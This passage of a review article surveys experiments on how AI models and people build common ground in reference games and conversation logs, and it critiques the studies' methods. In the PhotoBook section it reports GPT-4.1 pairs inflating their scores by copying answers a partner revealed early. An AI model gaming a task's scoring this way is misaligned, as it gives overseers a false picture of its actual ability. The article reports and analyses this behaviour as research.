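The human baseline comes from careful players. The researchers offered places to 53 pairs and got usable data from 32, after removing sessions with signs of cheating or ignoring the instructions. Ordinary pairs might do somewhat worse, but they would have to do much worse to match the model's fall of 15 points a round.

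Zeng and colleagues also ran small follow-ups with pairs of models, each at most twice. One basket is worth 8.3 percentage points in a single run, so only large differences are informative. A shorter prompt didn't help, as accuracy went from 100% to 75%. Pairing GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro gave 50% in the last round, whichever model directed. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the partner, accuracy was 25% or 33% in the first round and 8% or 63% in the last, depending on which model directed.

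With GPT-5.2's reasoning turned on at low, medium and high settings, accuracy was between 92% and 100% in 11 of the 12 rounds. Accuracy didn't rise steadily, so Zeng and colleagues see no sign of growing common ground. But it didn't fall steadily either, which suggests that the decline in the main experiment was not a fixed property of the model.

In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had 40 people solve puzzles with GPT-4.1, an older model. One partner could see a target pattern of four pieces and told the other which of 24 easily confused pieces to place, and where. The same pieces came up in all four puzzles, yet here too the pairs were no more accurate at the end than at the start. They solved more puzzles when the partner giving instructions received snapshots of the work in progress.

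Each combination of role and view had only ten people, and a single misplaced piece counted as failure, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. It also didn't pair people with each other for comparison. In a later paper, Zeng and colleagues point out that people in the experiment adopted GPT-4.1's names for the pieces more often than it adopted theirs.

### Tangrams with GPT-5

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, February 2026) reported nearly the opposite result for pairs of models. The study used GPT-5 on its low reasoning setting. Each pair saw the same 10 tangrams for 50 rounds, and every figure came up once in each of five blocks. In each round, the director sent a single description, the matcher chose a figure without replying, and both then saw the right answer. The players then swapped roles. GPT-5 received the same instructions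 as the human players, who were undergraduates, plus some directions about format.

| | Two people | A person and GPT-5 | Two copies of GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in the first block | 81% | 54% | 56% |
| Correct by the end | 93% | about 70% | 99% |
| Words per description, first block | 20 | between the other two | 58 |
| Words per description, last block | 6 | about 30 | 56 |
| Descriptions using only a comparison, such as "the ice skater" | 68% | 24% | 5% |

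Pairs of GPT-5 copies did badly at first, no better than a person paired with GPT-5, but jumped to 86% in the second block. A fixed way of seeing the figures, shared from the start, can't explain that jump, so they must have learned from the feedback. They could have done this simply by repeating the earlier description almost word for word, which lets the matcher recall which figure that description turned out to mean. Tan and colleagues' open-weight models seemed to do something similar when they matched words in the players' history.

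The mixed pairs improved about as steadily as the human pairs, but from a much lower starting point. Jones and colleagues found two possible reasons in the messages. First, people wrote longer descriptions to GPT-5 than to each other. Second, directors generally repeated more of a description if it had worked the last time, but when GPT-5 described a figure to a person, its wording didn't reliably depend on whether the person had understood.

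Model pairs had about twice the lexical overlap of human pairs by the last block, but part of that difference comes from the measure. In February, Jones and colleagues divided the number of words that two descriptions share by the number of different words across both. If "skater with two arms" becomes "skater", the score is 1/4. On the January measure it would be 1, because "skater" had appeared before. The February measure therefore lowers the scores of pairs that shorten their descriptions, but has almost no such effect on a pair that repeats 56 words.

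In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues tested whether the mixed pairs were failing because of GPT-5's style. They prompted the model to use comparisons, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them over the game. They adjusted the prompt in games between two copies of GPT-5 until the descriptions looked like people's and shrank at a similar rate. Then 39 people played with this version, 39 played with the original, and 32 pairs of people played together.

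The new prompt made GPT-5 write more like a person. It relied on comparisons in 53% of its descriptions, and the messages in mixed pairs were no longer than those between people. Participants took the model for a human 59% of the time, compared with 12% under the original prompt and 84% for real people. Mixed pairs became slightly more accurate but remained far less accurate than pairs of people, and their descriptions overlapped less from block to block.

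Two copies of GPT-5 with the same prompt were highly accurate and concise. This is weaker evidence because the researchers had tuned the prompt on games of exactly this kind, but it does show that GPT-5 could play the game with short names when the other player was also GPT-5.

### Why the two studies disagreed

In both the January and February studies, mixed pairs did worse than human pairs. The accuracy of model pairs fell from 92% to 77% in one study and rose from 56% to 99% in the other. The studies used different models, pictures, roles and prompts, and kept different information in the model's memory.

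A person who has played two rounds remembers roughly what the baskets looked like, but a model has only its context window. In the January design, GPT-5.2 kept the text of the earlier conversation but not the pictures from earlier rounds. Its context might include a statement that "basket 7" had been a rabbit, without the picture that showed which arrangement this referred to. Because the order changed every round, the old numbers were misleading, and a model that relied on them would describe baskets in the wrong order. Zeng and colleagues saw this error, among others, but did not trace it to this cause.

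The January instructions may also have discouraged the models from using their history. The text with each picture stated that feedback from previous rounds showed "DIFFERENT baskets", but the baskets were the same and only their order had changed. A model that took the text literally would have had no reason to reuse a name from an earlier round.

Jones and colleagues instead treated the context window as the model's memory. They kept in it what a person could have recalled, including the earlier pictures, in the order it appeared.

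In June 2026, members of both teams published a joint experiment to find the cause of their disagreement. Zeng and colleagues combined the baskets and fixed roles from January with five rounds and the fuller memory from February. Before each round, the model received a picture and a transcript of every earlier round, with correct placements marked in green and wrong ones in red. The researchers also told the models that the same baskets came back each time and asked them to carry forward useful names.

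They tested two models with each of two prompts, running ten games per combination, 40 in all, always between two copies of the same model. One prompt recreated the general instruction from January: "Be concise but informative; favor short turns over longer ones." The other, based on the human-like prompt from February, told the director to make descriptions "AS SHORT AS POSSIBLE" and to use one or two words in later rounds.

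Accuracy was high in all four combinations, so the steep decline did not recur after the change. The lowest final score that the researchers single out is 92.5%, for GPT-5.2 when it was explicitly told to be brief. With the general instruction, GPT-5.2 remained wordy, using 1,251 words a round compared with about 1,390 in January. The explicit order cut this by 63%, to about 465 words. GPT-5.5 shortened its messages even more. By the fifth round it needed only 33 words to refer to all 12 baskets, and every one of those words had appeared in the round before.

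Zeng and colleagues conclude that prompt style explains why the earlier studies disagreed. That is convincing for message length but not for accuracy, which was high under both prompts. The January decline probably came from the missing pictures, the misleading instruction or another change the researchers made at the same time, such as replacing the matcher's text record of its placements with a picture. The June experiment can't separate these causes. The small January runs with reasoning turned on suggest that GPT-5.2 could sometimes cope even with the poorer memory.

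Nobody appears to have repeated the game with people after these corrections. The January study's worst result, for people directed by GPT-5.2, may therefore be partly due to the same faults, since baskets described in the wrong order contributed to it. But corrections probably would not close the whole gap, because GPT-5 had the earlier pictures in the February study and its games with people still ended at about 70%.

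### What could explain the gap

Jones and colleagues suggest that models are wordy because producing words takes them no effort. People spend time and effort on every word, and a long description is hard to remember. A model can look back at all of its earlier words and is no worse off using 56 words where 6 would do. The June prompt that produced short messages introduced an artificial delay, claiming that the waiting partner would receive each message at half a second per character, or 100 seconds for a 200-character description. Training can also discourage long messages, as it did in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, which penalized speakers for length.

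This explains wordiness well, but it doesn't explain why mixed pairs choose the wrong figure. With the human-like prompt, messages in GPT-5's games with people were as short as those between people, yet most of the difference in accuracy remained. It also doesn't fully explain length. On Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's view, partners minimize their combined effort, and long messages take effort to read. A model that took account of its reader would therefore have a reason to be brief even if writing took no effort.

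Perhaps people and models see the figures differently. This explanation fits the tangrams best. GPT-5 mostly described shapes and their positions, while people saw dancers and skaters. Telling GPT-5 to use comparisons changed its words, but a person may not see a dancer in the figure that GPT-5 calls "leaping dancer". Another copy of GPT-5 would presumably identify that figure more easily. In Wang and Rambow's tests, models also did better with GPT-5.4's descriptions than with people's, which is consistent with this.

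The basket results fit this explanation less well. In the first round, people found the right basket from GPT-5.2's descriptions 85% of the time, slightly more often than from other people's, so they evidently understood the model. The difficulty at that stage came when GPT-5.2 had to understand a person. In the tangram experiment, players swapped roles, but Jones and colleagues report only one accuracy figure for mixed pairs, so it isn't clear whether the same asymmetry occurred there.

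Some models may also differ less from people in how they see. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to people on tangrams in Wang and Rambow's tests and equaled them on one of the two sets of baskets. No one has published a live game between Gemini 3.1 Pro and a person. If seeing is the main problem, such pairs should start well above the 54% that people paired with GPT-5 managed.

People's own behavior may cause some of the trouble. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Corti and Gillespie, in which people were less likely to repair misunderstandings if they believed their partner was an AI. The matchers who stopped asking GPT-5.2 questions may have done so for this reason, or because they had learned that its answers didn't help. Low expectations can't fully explain the poor results, because more than half of the people who played with the human-like version of GPT-5 thought it was a person,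 and those pairs still did much worse than human ones.

Zeng and colleagues favor a different explanation for the wordiness, that models can follow a specific instruction to be brief but fail to infer from a general principle that they should be brief. GPT-5.5's prompt effectively included Grice's maxim of quantity, and the model had a record showing that its partner understood, but it still wrote full captions in the fifth round.

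The two prompts, though, differed in more than the instruction to be brief. The general one told the director to encourage confirmation of each basket and the matcher to explain which features it was using. It also required the matcher to draft a question every time, even if only one basket fitted the description. Some of the wordiness therefore came from following the prompt. The missing experiment would add the instruction to be brief to the general prompt and change nothing else.

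But other evidence suggests that the prompt isn't the only problem. When Zeng and colleagues removed most of the communication rules in January, GPT-5.2 still used 905 to 1,173 words a round. The February comparison is cleaner, because people and GPT-5 received the same instructions. Without being told to, people cut their descriptions from 20 words to 6, while GPT-5 cut its own from 58 to 56.

The short messages that models produce when instructed to also develop differently from people's. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's directors started with 41 words because they couldn't yet count on their partner seeing a figure the same way, and they used fewer as evidence of a shared view grew. GPT-5.5 was already brief in the first round, before its partner had understood anything, which would be risky with a person. In some of the less accurate games, a model kept a label such as "dark round basket" that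 fitted several baskets, whereas Hawkins and colleagues' directors tended to keep more detail for a figure that their partner had got wrong.

A model could also repeat a short name without having agreed on it with anyone. If any copy of GPT-5.5 would understand "bunny red eye", then the name depends little on the particular partner and isn't a conceptual pact in Brennan and Clark's sense. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) argues for this reading based on a comparison with artificially matched pairs. The June games can't settle the question because the players never changed partners.

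## Studies of recorded and simulated conversations

Experiments with live partners are slow to run, and people can't play the same game twice without remembering it. Researchers have therefore also studied simulated and recorded conversations. They have had copies of a model talk to each other, given models transcripts of people talking, and searched the logs of chatbots already in use.

These methods can cover thousands of exchanges and let researchers rerun a conversation with one thing changed, such as the pictures or the partner. But they don't capture how a live partner would react. A copy of a model has the same tendencies as the original, the people in a transcript can't answer questions, and a log doesn't show what a user would have done after a better reply. GPT-5, from August 2025, is the strongest model in any of these studies. Nobody appears to have published similar work on GPT-6.2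 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

### Artificial pairs made from real conversations

The players in the GPT-5.5 games always had the same partner, so it was unclear whether their short names were agreements with that partner. In June 2026, *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* presented a way to change the partners after the games, by joining parts of different conversations.

The human conversations come from the KTH Tangrams corpus, which contains recordings of 42 pairs speaking English. One player described a colored piece on a board of 20, and the other had to click on it. A correct click earned a point, and the players then swapped roles. A wrong click lost two points, and the round continued. The researchers had 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies play a typed version, with reasoning set to high and all earlier messages and pictures in the models' context. The guesser chose a piece by giving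 its two-letter label instead of clicking, but the rules forbade the players to mention labels while they talked.

A program made each artificial pair by matching a round from one conversation with a round from another that had the same target, came at about the same stage of the game and, where possible, had a similar number of turns. It then treated one player from each conversation as partners, although the two had never described the figure to each other, only to other people.

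Suppose one pair of players settled on "the batman" for a figure and another on "the crown". Partners reuse their pair's name, so their wording overlaps. Matching a player from the first pair with one from the second removes this overlap, because each name came from one pair's history. If all four players would have said "green crown" to anyone, the overlap remains. The size of the drop in overlap therefore indicates how much the wording depended on the partner.

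People shared much less wording in the artificial pairs than in the real conversations. About one turn in five in the real conversations contained wording that both players used, and the odds of this were nearly seven times as high as in the artificial pairs. The 21 artificial human pairs had only 14 shared expressions in total. GPT-5 showed no such drop, with shared wording in 97.9% of cases in the real pairs and 98.2% in the artificial ones.

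The main reason is probably that GPT-5's descriptions were so long. The GPT-5 pairs used 117,026 words in 2,039 turns, or about 57 words a turn, while people used 68,187 words in 10,254 turns, or fewer than 7 a turn. A typical GPT-5 description was "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch". Two descriptions like that of the same piece will almost certainly have something in common, so the measure was already at its ceiling and could hardly have shown an effect of shared history.

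A finer count is consistent with a small effect. Real GPT-5 pairs had about 3.4 clusters of similar shared expressions per round, and artificial pairs had 2.2. Some of that difference must come from game length, since the real games averaged 20 rounds and the artificial ones 12, and a longer game gives any phrase more chances to recur. Length matters even more for the human figures, because the real conversations averaged 78 rounds and the artificial ones 10. The program also matched GPT-5's rounds on the exact piece but people's only on its outline, so two people in an artificial pair might have been describing pieces of different colors. The drop from real to artificial pairs is therefore somewhat exaggerated for people.

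A simpler comparison, which uses no artificial pairs, supports the same conclusion. When a piece came up for the second time, people's descriptions fell from an average of 29 words to 15, while GPT-5's fell from 72 to 69.

The researchers also report that GPT-5 pairs failed more often in later rounds. These failures were probably violations of the rule about labels, because there were 45 sessions and 45 unsuccessful rounds, every session ended when a player broke that rule, and a wrong guess only prolonged a round. That would mean that GPT-5 became more likely to mention a label as the game went on, but not that it lost track of the pieces. It is therefore doubtful that the increase in failures shows the models made poor use of their history, as the researchers suggest.

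The comparison shows that GPT-5's long descriptions were mostly not agreements with a partner. It doesn't show this for the short names GPT-5.5 produced when prompted to be brief. Applying the method to those games would be more informative, because the measure can fall a long way when names are two words long.

### Model pairs in the PhotoBook game

Pairs of models can also score well for reasons that have little to do with understanding each other. Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, used PhotoBook, a game for which an earlier team had collected 2,506 conversations between people. Each player sees a private set of similar-looking photographs and must find out by talking which of three of them the partner also has. The photographs reappear in later rounds, so players can reuse their descriptions.

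Imai and colleagues had two copies of each of three models play 50 games together, stopping each game after three rounds. A perfect score was 18, and random guessing would average 9.

| | Score | Words per game | Turns per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.6 | 806 | 15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.5 | 428 | 23 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 800 | 15 |
| People | 16.6 | 338 | 74 |

GPT-4.1 scored fairly close to people, but part of its score came from copying. Players sometimes revealed their answers, such as "common, different, common", before the round was over. The two players have different photographs in different positions, so copying a partner's answers is a poor strategy, but it works when the correct answers happen to be the same for both, as they were in 56 of the 150 rounds. GPT-4.1 scored 1.1 points higher (out of 6) in those rounds than in the others, while for people the difference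 was less than 0.1. If GPT-4.1 had done no better in those rounds than in the others, its total would have been about 13.8.

People scored higher as the game went on and used fewer words with each round. GPT-4o-mini's scores also rose, but those of GPT-4.1 and Claude fell. GPT-4o-mini and Claude used more words in the second round than in the first. People also stopped introducing new words for a photograph sooner than any of the models did.

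Imai and colleagues then measured how well each description matched its photograph using CLIPScore, the automatic measure on which GPT-4o's captions had scored higher than people's in the RefOI test. People's descriptions matched the photographs less closely as the rounds went on, probably because they dropped details that the partner no longer needed, but their game scores improved. Across all players, closer matches were not associated with higher game scores.

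Some of these differences disappeared with a revised prompt, which instructed GPT-4.1 to ask short questions and not hint at its guesses, and explained that shorter conversations would earn more points. The gain from coinciding answers fell from 1.1 points to 0.26. GPT-4.1's scores rose over the rounds while its word count fell, though less steeply than people's. So these older models could behave more like people when a prompt spelled out what to do, as newer ones could in the basket games, but they didn't when they received much the same instructions as people.

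Bingham cites a 2025 study by Zhao and Conwell that found the same result with tangrams instead of photographs. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, played Hawkins and colleagues' tangram game with copies of themselves. Unlike the human pairs in that game, the model pairs formed no stable conventions.

### Models as overhearers

Researchers can use a transcript of two people talking to test whether a model follows the common ground the pair has built. The standard human comparison is a 1989 experiment by Michael Schober and Herbert Clark. Matchers who could talk to the director arranged their cards almost perfectly. Overhearers who heard every word but couldn't speak got about 80% right in the first round and 90% by the fourth. People who only began listening in the third round, after the players had settled on names for the cards, got 68% to 73%, even when they could pause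 the recording.

In *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with models. They used unpublished recordings from 2001, so the models can't have seen them in training. Ten pairs of students had matched pictures of dogs and baskets over four rounds each, without error. The model received the transcript of a round and a picture of 13 numbered objects, in a new order each time, and had to list the ten that the director had described.

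Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o averaged between 46% and 77%, depending on the round and the objects. Results for open-weight models ranged from 4%, below the roughly 8% expected from guessing, to 43%. The order of the objects in the picture strongly affected scores. When GPT-4o and Gemini received the same conversation 30 times with the objects in different orders, the middle half of their scores typically spanned about 20 points.

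Wang and colleagues conclude that models don't improve consistently as they overhear more of a conversation. That conclusion is fair for the open-weight models, some of which got worse, but harsh for the two best models. When they started from the first round, Gemini gained 2.6 points a round on baskets and 3.5 on dogs, and GPT-4o gained 1.9 and 3.4. Schober and Clark's overhearers gained 10 points over four rounds, a little over 3 points a round. The models started much lower, but their rate of learning was not obviously different. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different people and materials, and Wang and colleagues didn't test any human overhearers.

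In follow-up experiments, removing hesitations and other informal features from the transcripts made no difference. Giving the model one description at a time, instead of a whole round, raised GPT-4o's accuracy on dogs by 16 points and Qwen2.5-VL 32B's by 13 to 17 points. Part of the problem was therefore following a long conversation and keeping ten answers in order. Supplying all four rounds at once lowered accuracy, by 14 to 26 points for GPT-4o in the later rounds.

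Telling the models the correct answers after each round didn't help either. Earlier answers had helped in Tan and colleagues' tangram test, where each figure kept its letter, but here the numbers changed every round. To use the feedback, a model had to check which basket had been number 7 in the earlier picture and find that basket in the new one.

### What both people can see and what they have agreed

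An overhearer can also go wrong by assuming that the speakers understand each other. Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026) tested this in *Seeing Is Not Sharing* with the HCRC Map Task, a collection of recorded conversations from 1991. One person describes a route on a map and the other draws it on a second map, which differs slightly. For example, the first map might show two parked vans and the second only one. When the first person says "the parked van", the two may have different vans in mind without noticing.

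Annotators had recorded how both people interpreted each of 13,077 referring expressions across 128 conversations. The researchers asked models whether the two interpretations matched at that point in the conversation. The interpretations matched in 72% of cases. In most of the others, the listener had not yet settled on an interpretation, and in 239 the two people had settled on different landmarks.

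The main model was Qwen3-VL 8B. The table shows how often it answered yes and how often it was right in each kind of case.

| What it received with the dialogue | Answered yes | Right when interpretations matched | Right when they didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52% | 59% | 68% |
| Both maps | 73% | 82% | 52% |
| Written lists of the landmarks | 68% | 76% | 53% |
| Written account of how the maps differ | 72% | 81% | 53% |
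| Blank pictures | 18% | 22% | 91% |
| Maps with unrelated landmarks | 19% | 22% | 88% |

When given the maps, the model found more of the real agreements but missed more of the cases where there was none. Written information about the maps had nearly the same effect, while blank or unrelated pictures had the opposite effect. The cause was therefore the information about the scene, not the presence of images. The researchers attribute this to the model treating a landmark on both maps as already agreed on, when the two people only could agree on it.

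Another, simpler interpretation is that the maps mostly made the model more likely to say yes. Its average accuracy over the two kinds of case rose only from 63% to 67%. With both maps, its overall accuracy was 73.7%, compared with 72.1% for always answering yes. However, the researchers point out that the model was very confident in its wrong answers with the maps, which suggests more than a small shift in its threshold for saying yes. It was also more likely to say yes the more often a landmark had been mentioned, which is sensible in general but doesn't help when repetition hides a misunderstanding.

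The maps also made Qwen3-VL 2B and Gemma 3 4B answer yes more often, but made Qwen3-VL 4B more cautious. Gemma 3 12B seldom answered yes with or without them. All five models are small, and the Gemma models had some trouble reading the hand-drawn maps. The error is worth looking for in larger models, but these results aren't evidence that they make it.

### Checking understanding in real use

Chatbots could avoid some misunderstandings in conversation by asking questions. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied how often they do. They compared logs from WildChat (conversations with OpenAI models) and Bing Chat with MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which one person played the assistant for another. They used GPT-4o-mini to sort the turns into types, such as clarifying a point, asking a follow-up question or correcting a misunderstanding.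 Its labels agreed reasonably well with those of three of the researchers (0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Users did most of the work of reaching an understanding. They clarified something in 6% of their turns, while the models did so in 2%. Users also asked about 16 times as many follow-up questions as the models. In the conversations between people, the person asking for help asked only 1.7 times as many as the person playing the assistant. The models instead answered more than the user had asked in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. A long answer can substitute for a question, since someone who asks for a story and gets a plan, a story and some writing tips may find what they wanted somewhere in the reply.

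Shaikh and colleagues compare models with the models' own users when they conclude that models were three times less likely than people to clarify. Human assistants also clarified in only 2% of their turns. But chatbot users had to correct or reword something in about 23% of their turns, against 7% when the assistant was a person. The tasks weren't the same, and people may well ask a chatbot for vaguer things. Still, a rate of clarification that suits well-defined requests is probably too low for the requests that chatbots get.

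Some users gave up and started again. Among WildChat users with several sessions, 10.7% of sessions began by repeating or correcting a request from the previous half hour. Misunderstandings also tended to follow one another. The chance that a user's turn dealt with a misunderstanding was 12% at the start and 30% if the user's previous turn had also dealt with one. The researchers describe early failures as leading to later ones, though some requests are hard and would cause repeated trouble anyway.

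They also used about 1,800 requests from the logs to build a test called RIFTS, which measures whether a model asks when it should and only then. Most of the leading models of early 2025 did badly. The study covers only written exchanges, so it doesn't show whether models check more or less often when a picture or a voice is involved.

### Storing common ground as pictures

A model that reaches an understanding with its partner also has to keep a record of it. This record is usually text in the context window, but long text causes problems, as the overhearing experiments showed. In *Using Machine Mental Imagery for Representing Common Ground in Situated Dialogue*, Mohapatra, Romary and colleagues (2026) tried keeping the record as images instead.

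One study used transcripts of a game in which two people move through the rooms of a virtual building, each seeing only the current room, and try to meet by typing messages. Qwen3-VL 32B classified each message as describing a new room, adding something to the current one, or skippable. An image generator then drew or updated a simple sketch in three versions, and the system kept the one that fitted the most facts. Outlines were black for things a speaker had confirmed, red for things whose position was unknown, and blue for assumptions. Each speaker had a separate set of sketches, and short notes recorded how the rooms connected.

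The system then answered 200 questions, 50 of each of four kinds, that one player might ask the other about what they had seen. For comparison, the researchers replaced the sketches with written summaries, used sketches and summaries together, or gave models the whole transcript. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Record | Order of events | Layout | Properties of things | Implied facts | Average |
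|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript, Qwen3-VL 32B | 18 | 10 | 20 | 24 | 18 |
| Whole transcript, QwQ 32B (text-only model) | 32 | 38 | 40 | 40 | 37.5 |
| Written summaries | 42 | 26 | 44 | 46 | 39.5 |
| Sketches | 50 | 24 | 44 | 58 | 44 |
| Sketches and summaries | 58 | 44 | 64 | 52 | 54.5 |

Sketches outscored summaries by nine questions out of 200, which could easily be chance. Keeping both was clearly better than keeping either alone. Building the record step by step also made a large difference for Qwen3-VL, but the text-only model did nearly as well from the raw transcript as Qwen3-VL did from summaries.

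In one example, a player visited a bathroom with a red rug and, much later, a bathroom with a yellow rug and a red tub. When asked for the color of the rug in the room with the red tub, the system with summaries answered "red" because its summary had mixed up the details. The system with sketches answered correctly, since a sketch has to show a particular rug next to a particular tub.

The failures mostly involve the kind of inference that Grice described. A player whose partner had mentioned a blue wall asked, "It's not yellow?", which implies that the player's own wall was yellow. The system treated the message as containing nothing to draw and skipped it. In another case, a player asked, "Do you remember the color of the walls of my first room?" The system found the right sketch, with a note that the room was red, but answered only "yes".

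Drawings are also bad at recording what isn't the case. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) proposes a record for reference games that explicitly lists the names the players have ruled out, alongside separate lists of those they have settled on and those still under negotiation. A listener with such a record could tell a name that the director had merely suggested from one that both players had accepted, a distinction that Qwen3-VL 8B seemed to miss in the map conversations. The proposal covers how to keep the record, but isn't a complete system that can play the game with a partner.

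### Puzzles with divided information

Keeping such a record is harder when more people are involved and each knows something different. Zhu, Bradford and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles*, filmed groups of four building a structure from large Lego blocks. Three directors each had a picture of one side, and only the fourth person, the builder, could touch the blocks. The directors didn't know which side they had, so they had to work out how their views fitted together. They talked, pointed and nodded, and the group finished when all three directors were satisfied.

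The researchers annotated ten of these sessions, recording what people said about the blocks, their gestures and every move the builder made. They gave the annotations, not the video, to Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and GPT-5-mini, and used GPT-5 where GPT-5-mini left out answers. The models had to list how the blocks were arranged after each step and, in a separate task, which beliefs the group shared.

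The score was twice the number of items that the model's list shared with the reference list, divided by the combined length of the two lists. If a model lists four relations between blocks, and three of them are among the six on the reference list, the score is 6/10, or 0.6. For the finished structure, Qwen3 scored 0.67, Llama 0.47 and GPT-5 0.25, averaged over nine groups. The scores for single steps were 0.14 or less.

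GPT-5 scored exactly zero for two of the groups, although it had been the best of the three models when it received only the builder's moves. Trouble with the format of the annotations or the answers is a more likely explanation than GPT-5 understanding these conversations less well than a model with 4 billion parameters. The study also can't show how well a model would follow the sessions from the video, with the pointing and the blocks in view, because annotators had already identified what could be seen and heard.

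The scores for shared beliefs are even harder to interpret. The reference list came from rules that assume people believe what they see, do and say, and that count a belief as shared once at least two people accept it. GPT-5's answers overlapped most with this list, scoring 0.36 by the end of a session. But the rules themselves scored only 0.37 when the researchers used them to predict the finished structure. A model that departs from the rules may therefore be wrong, or it may be describing the group's beliefs more accurately.

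The tenth group took 54 minutes, compared with an average of 7 for the others, and built the wrong structure. Both Qwen3 and GPT-5 matched the rules' list of shared beliefs perfectly for this session. The researchers explain that the group was so confused that it had few shared beliefs, and that the models correctly found few. A model that tended to report few shared beliefs whatever the group was doing would also have scored well here.

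## Comparisons with how people process language

Two listeners can reach the same answer in different ways, so psychologists study how people process language by measuring things like how long they take to respond, where they look before a sentence ends, and how alike two sounds seem to them. Researchers have now given some of the same materials to multimodal models. Tan and colleagues made a simple comparison of this kind in their tangram study and found weak correlations between models and people on individual descriptions. Nobody appears to have published comparisons with finer measures for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, and most of the models in existing studies date from 2024 or earlier.

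### Details that a sentence implies

Someone who reads that a man hammered a nail into a wall can work out that the nail is horizontal, although the sentence doesn't say so. According to the theory of embodied simulation, readers understand such a sentence partly by re-creating the sight, sound or movement, using some of the same parts of the brain that they would use to perceive the event. The theory is about people and doesn't address the philosophical question of whether words can have meaning for something without a body. Psychologists test it by showing a picture of a nail after the sentence and asking whether the sentence mentioned the object. The answer is yes whichever way the nail points, but people answer faster when it is horizontal.

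Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024), in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?*, gave the materials from five experiments of this type to ImageBind, a 2023 model that converts text, pictures and sounds into vectors in one shared space but doesn't generate text. They checked whether a sentence's vector was closer to that of the picture or sound that matched the implied detail than to that of the one that didn't. To find out where failures came from, they also wrote plain statements of each detail, such as "the nail was horizontal", and compared these with the sentences and with the pictures and sounds.

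| Detail | What the sentences described | Sentence matched picture or sound | Sentence matched plain statement | Plain statement matched picture or sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | An eagle in its nest or in the sky | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Color | Coffee with or without milk | Yes | Not reliably | Yes |
| Orientation | A nail going into a wall or a floor | No | No | Yes |
| Size | A bottle nearby or far away | No | No | No |
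| Volume | A baby crying nearby or down the hall | No | No | No |

ImageBind could tell a horizontal nail from a vertical one, but it didn't infer from the words "hammering into a wall" that the nail was horizontal. For size and volume, it failed both to tell the difference and to make the inference, perhaps because captions seldom mention how big or loud something seems from where the viewer stands. Three versions of CLIP, a model trained only to match pictures with captions, also showed the shape effect, but only the largest showed the color effect. The color test had just 12 groups of items, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

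GPT-2, which was trained only on text, didn't match any of the sentences to the plain statements. Jones, Bergen and Trott consider this consistent with the idea that training on images matters, but the support is weak because the difference between GPT-2 and ImageBind on this test wasn't statistically reliable.

The researchers then tested whether the models could account for people's response times. In nearly 17,000 trials from earlier experiments, people took 47 milliseconds longer on average when the picture didn't match. ImageBind's similarity scores helped predict response times, mainly for shape. A difference of 1 in similarity corresponded to 823 milliseconds, but matching and mismatching pictures typically differed by only about 0.01, which would correspond to roughly 8 milliseconds. Most of the slowdown remained after the researchers controlled for the model's scores.

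How a model combines words and pictures may also matter. ViLT, which processes both in a single network, predicted people's times on the shape items better than CLIP, which processes them separately until the last step. ViLT was trained on about 4 million captioned pictures and CLIP on 400 million. But BridgeTower, which mixes words and pictures more than CLIP does, predicted people's times worst, so closer mixing doesn't reliably improve the fit.

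Nobody appears to have repeated these five tests on current generative models. Two later, related studies examine whether training on images changes how a model handles words when no picture is present. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, wrote 1,400 questions that people can answer by imagining a sensation, such as whether your elbows are higher than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. People were right 86% of the time, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was right 69% of the time. Four models built by adding image training to a language model scored on average only 2.3 points higher than the original language models.

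The other study, *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), found that image training helped in some comparisons. It used brain scans and eye tracking recorded while 52 people read 148 sentences. It compared three language models with image-trained versions of the same models, giving all of them only the text. The researchers used how strongly each model drew on one word when processing a later one to predict how often readers' eyes jumped back between those two words. The image-trained versions of Qwen2 and DeepSeek predicted these jumps slightly better than the originals. They were no better at predicting activity across the whole cortex, although their relative performance improved as the sentences described more visible things. The third pair, Mistral and Idefics2, showed neither effect. Image training had changed the language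 part of the model least in this pair, which could explain the result but doesn't prove the cause.

### Surprisal in place of eye movements

People use what they see to interpret a sentence before it ends. Suppose a table holds a big plate, a small plate, a big box and a small ball, and someone says "Click on the big". Listeners tend to look at the big plate before they hear the noun. The box is big too, but it is the only box, so a speaker who wanted it would have had no reason to mention its size. The listeners are applying Grice's maxim of quantity.

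Because models have no eye movements to track, McGee, Du and colleagues (2025) measured surprisal instead in *Multimodal Pragmatic Inference in Vision-Language Transformers*. A word with probability p has a surprisal of −log₂ p bits, so a word with a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and a word with a probability of 1/32 has 5 bits. The 3-bit gap means the first word is 2³, or 8, times as probable as the second. When a model splits a word into two tokens, their surprisals add up. If the first token has a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/4, the total is 1 + 2 = 3 bits, the same as for a word with a probability of 1/8.

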